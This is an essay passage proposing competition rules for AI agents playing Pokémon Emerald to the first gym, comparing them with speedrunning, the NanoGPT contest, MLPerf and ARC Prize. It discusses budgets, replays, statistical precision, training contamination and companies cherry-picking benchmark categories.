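In the Open category, entrants can build their agent however they like, as long as it plays through the screen and the buttons. Heatz could still train networks on the game, and Deepest could keep its guidebook. This resembles the NanoGPT contest, which fixes the data and the target and lets entrants change almost everything else. The Fixed category is closer to MLPerf's Closed division, with a harness similar to the one in ARC-AGI-3's Standard condition. Weak models may never reach the gym with so little help, so the organisers would rank unfinished attempts by PokéAgent's 15 milestones.

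The milestones shouldn't decide anything else. PokéAgent ranks entries by milestones before time, so an agent that used a glitch to skip one could beat Roxanne in record time and still rank below a slow agent that passed them all. Under the proposed rules, an agent only has to earn the badge to complete the run. The rules also settle the usual questions about an exploit in advance, because they state the permitted actions and the real goal.

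Pausing the game is the largest departure from PokéAgent, where the game keeps running while agents think. The Hamburg team noted that the delay between the evaluation program's input and output varied unpredictably. A button press that lands a few frames later can change a battle, so connection speed affects luck as well as time. With pauses, the organisers can replay an attempt exactly. Pausing also means that the sheet doesn't test how well an agent plays under time pressure, which would be a serious omission for a platform game but is a small one for *Pokémon*.

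The secret waiting period changes the random numbers, much as starting at a different moment does for a human player. It doesn't give every model equal luck, because once two agents press different buttons, their games diverge, and one may meet more wild Pokémon than the other. Organisers should also check beforehand that different waits produce different battles.

MLPerf's averaging method would be a mistake here because it drops the slowest result. If an agent finished nine runs and got stuck in one, this would hide its only failure. Ranking agents first by how many runs they finish keeps the failure visible, and the number of frames they took can then break ties.

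The limits are judgement calls. A million frames is about 4 hours 39 minutes of game time, more than three times what average players needed. Fable 5 spent $65.40 on reaching the first badge of *FireRed*, so $100 leaves some room, and ten attempts would cost at most $1,000. A careful model with expensive tokens might reach the spending limit while still making progress. The organisers should report such an attempt as unfinished within the budget, not as stuck.

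Entrants could disclose their harness on the card that Zhang and colleagues proposed, and should also record what they changed after watching the agent fail. Joel Zhang's path-finding agent would then be acceptable in Open if he added it before the scored attempts. Adding it while Gemini was stuck in the maze would end the attempt. Prime Intellect's reminder would also end an attempt, even though it only repeated an instruction.

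### Where the analogy with speedrunning is weakest

A speedrunning record shows that somebody did something once, but people who use an AI agent usually want to know what it will do next time. That is a good reason not to borrow the idea of a record, but a benchmark can still borrow the rest of the rules. The NanoGPT contest already makes contestants show that their program meets the target on average, and the *Emerald* sheet publishes every attempt. A benchmark can also list the best time beside the average to show what is possible.

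Ten attempts don't give a precise estimate. An agent that finishes seven times out of ten could have a true success rate anywhere between about 35% and 93%. Reliably telling an agent with a 70% success rate from one with a 90% rate would take about 60 attempts with each. That would cost $6,000 per agent at the spending limit, so the ranking should show close results as ties.

Speedrunners who break a record also normally share their route, and the next runner starts from there. NanoGPT contestants do the same, and much of the fall in the record time in 2025 came from methods nobody had published elsewhere. A benchmark with hidden games can't be as open, because publishing a route would reveal the hidden game.

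The best reply to the objection about hidden games is to share methods while hiding the games. MLCommons lets only the committee and the entrants see code during the review, then releases it to the public with the results. A game benchmark could similarly publish its replays when it retires a set of levels. This works, but the objection still applies to any benchmark that relies on hidden games, because outsiders have to trust the organisers until the release, which speedrunners don't have to do.

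Training raises a harder problem. Speedrunners are free to practise one game for years because the record is supposed to measure skill at that game. Researchers often want to draw conclusions about other games, and training an agent on the benchmark game makes those conclusions unreliable. Moving trained agents into the Open category deals only with training that entrants disclose, and a general model in the Fixed category may have been trained on hundreds of guides to *Emerald*.

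A hidden version of the game with a new map would detect only memorised routes. Comparing a famous game with an obscure one doesn't resolve the training objection either, as the *Tuxemon* test by Fujinuma and colleagues showed. That objection is the strongest of the five and remains unanswered, which is why the sheet's question mentions only *Emerald*.

Agent benchmark results are harder to check than speedruns or NanoGPT records, because the runs are long and the people who care most about the result may work for the labs. Volunteers can check a *Super Mario Bros.* run in minutes. NanoGPT records are almost as easy to check, since twenty runs of the 81.2-second record would take under half an hour, not counting preparation. MLPerf's reviewers work for the companies that enter, and its sample timetable still allows 26 days between submission and publication.

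Replays greatly reduce the work, because a computer can check all ten attempts without calling the model. Only the leading entries need an expensive rerun, and the entrant could pay for it. The objection is therefore manageable for the first gym, but it still holds for full games. Even ARC Prize, which has donors and staff, reports a single run per setting and reimburses outside entrants only up to $2,500 for a verified high score.

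Finally, having many categories lets companies pick one they can win. Dell Technologies (2023) announced that it led the market among server makers on a new MLPerf test of image generation, with a time of 46.7 minutes, and that it was the only vendor with a score for a system of that size. First place means little when no other vendor has a comparable score. In one 2022 round, 21 organisations submitted 5,300 performance results. HPCwire's *Nvidia, Qualcomm Shine in MLPerf Inference; Intel's Sapphire Rapids Makes an Appearance* (2022) observed that all the divisions allow finer comparisons but take some effort to understand.

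The *Emerald* sheet has only three categories, and a company that enters its model with its own memory settings must also accept a score in the Fixed harness. This prevents the most obvious cherry-picking, but the company can still advertise only the better score. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require any comparison to state differences in division, version and verification. MLCommons can insist on this because it owns the MLPerf trademark. A small group of volunteers could publish the same rule, but they would have little power to enforce it against a company promoting a new model.
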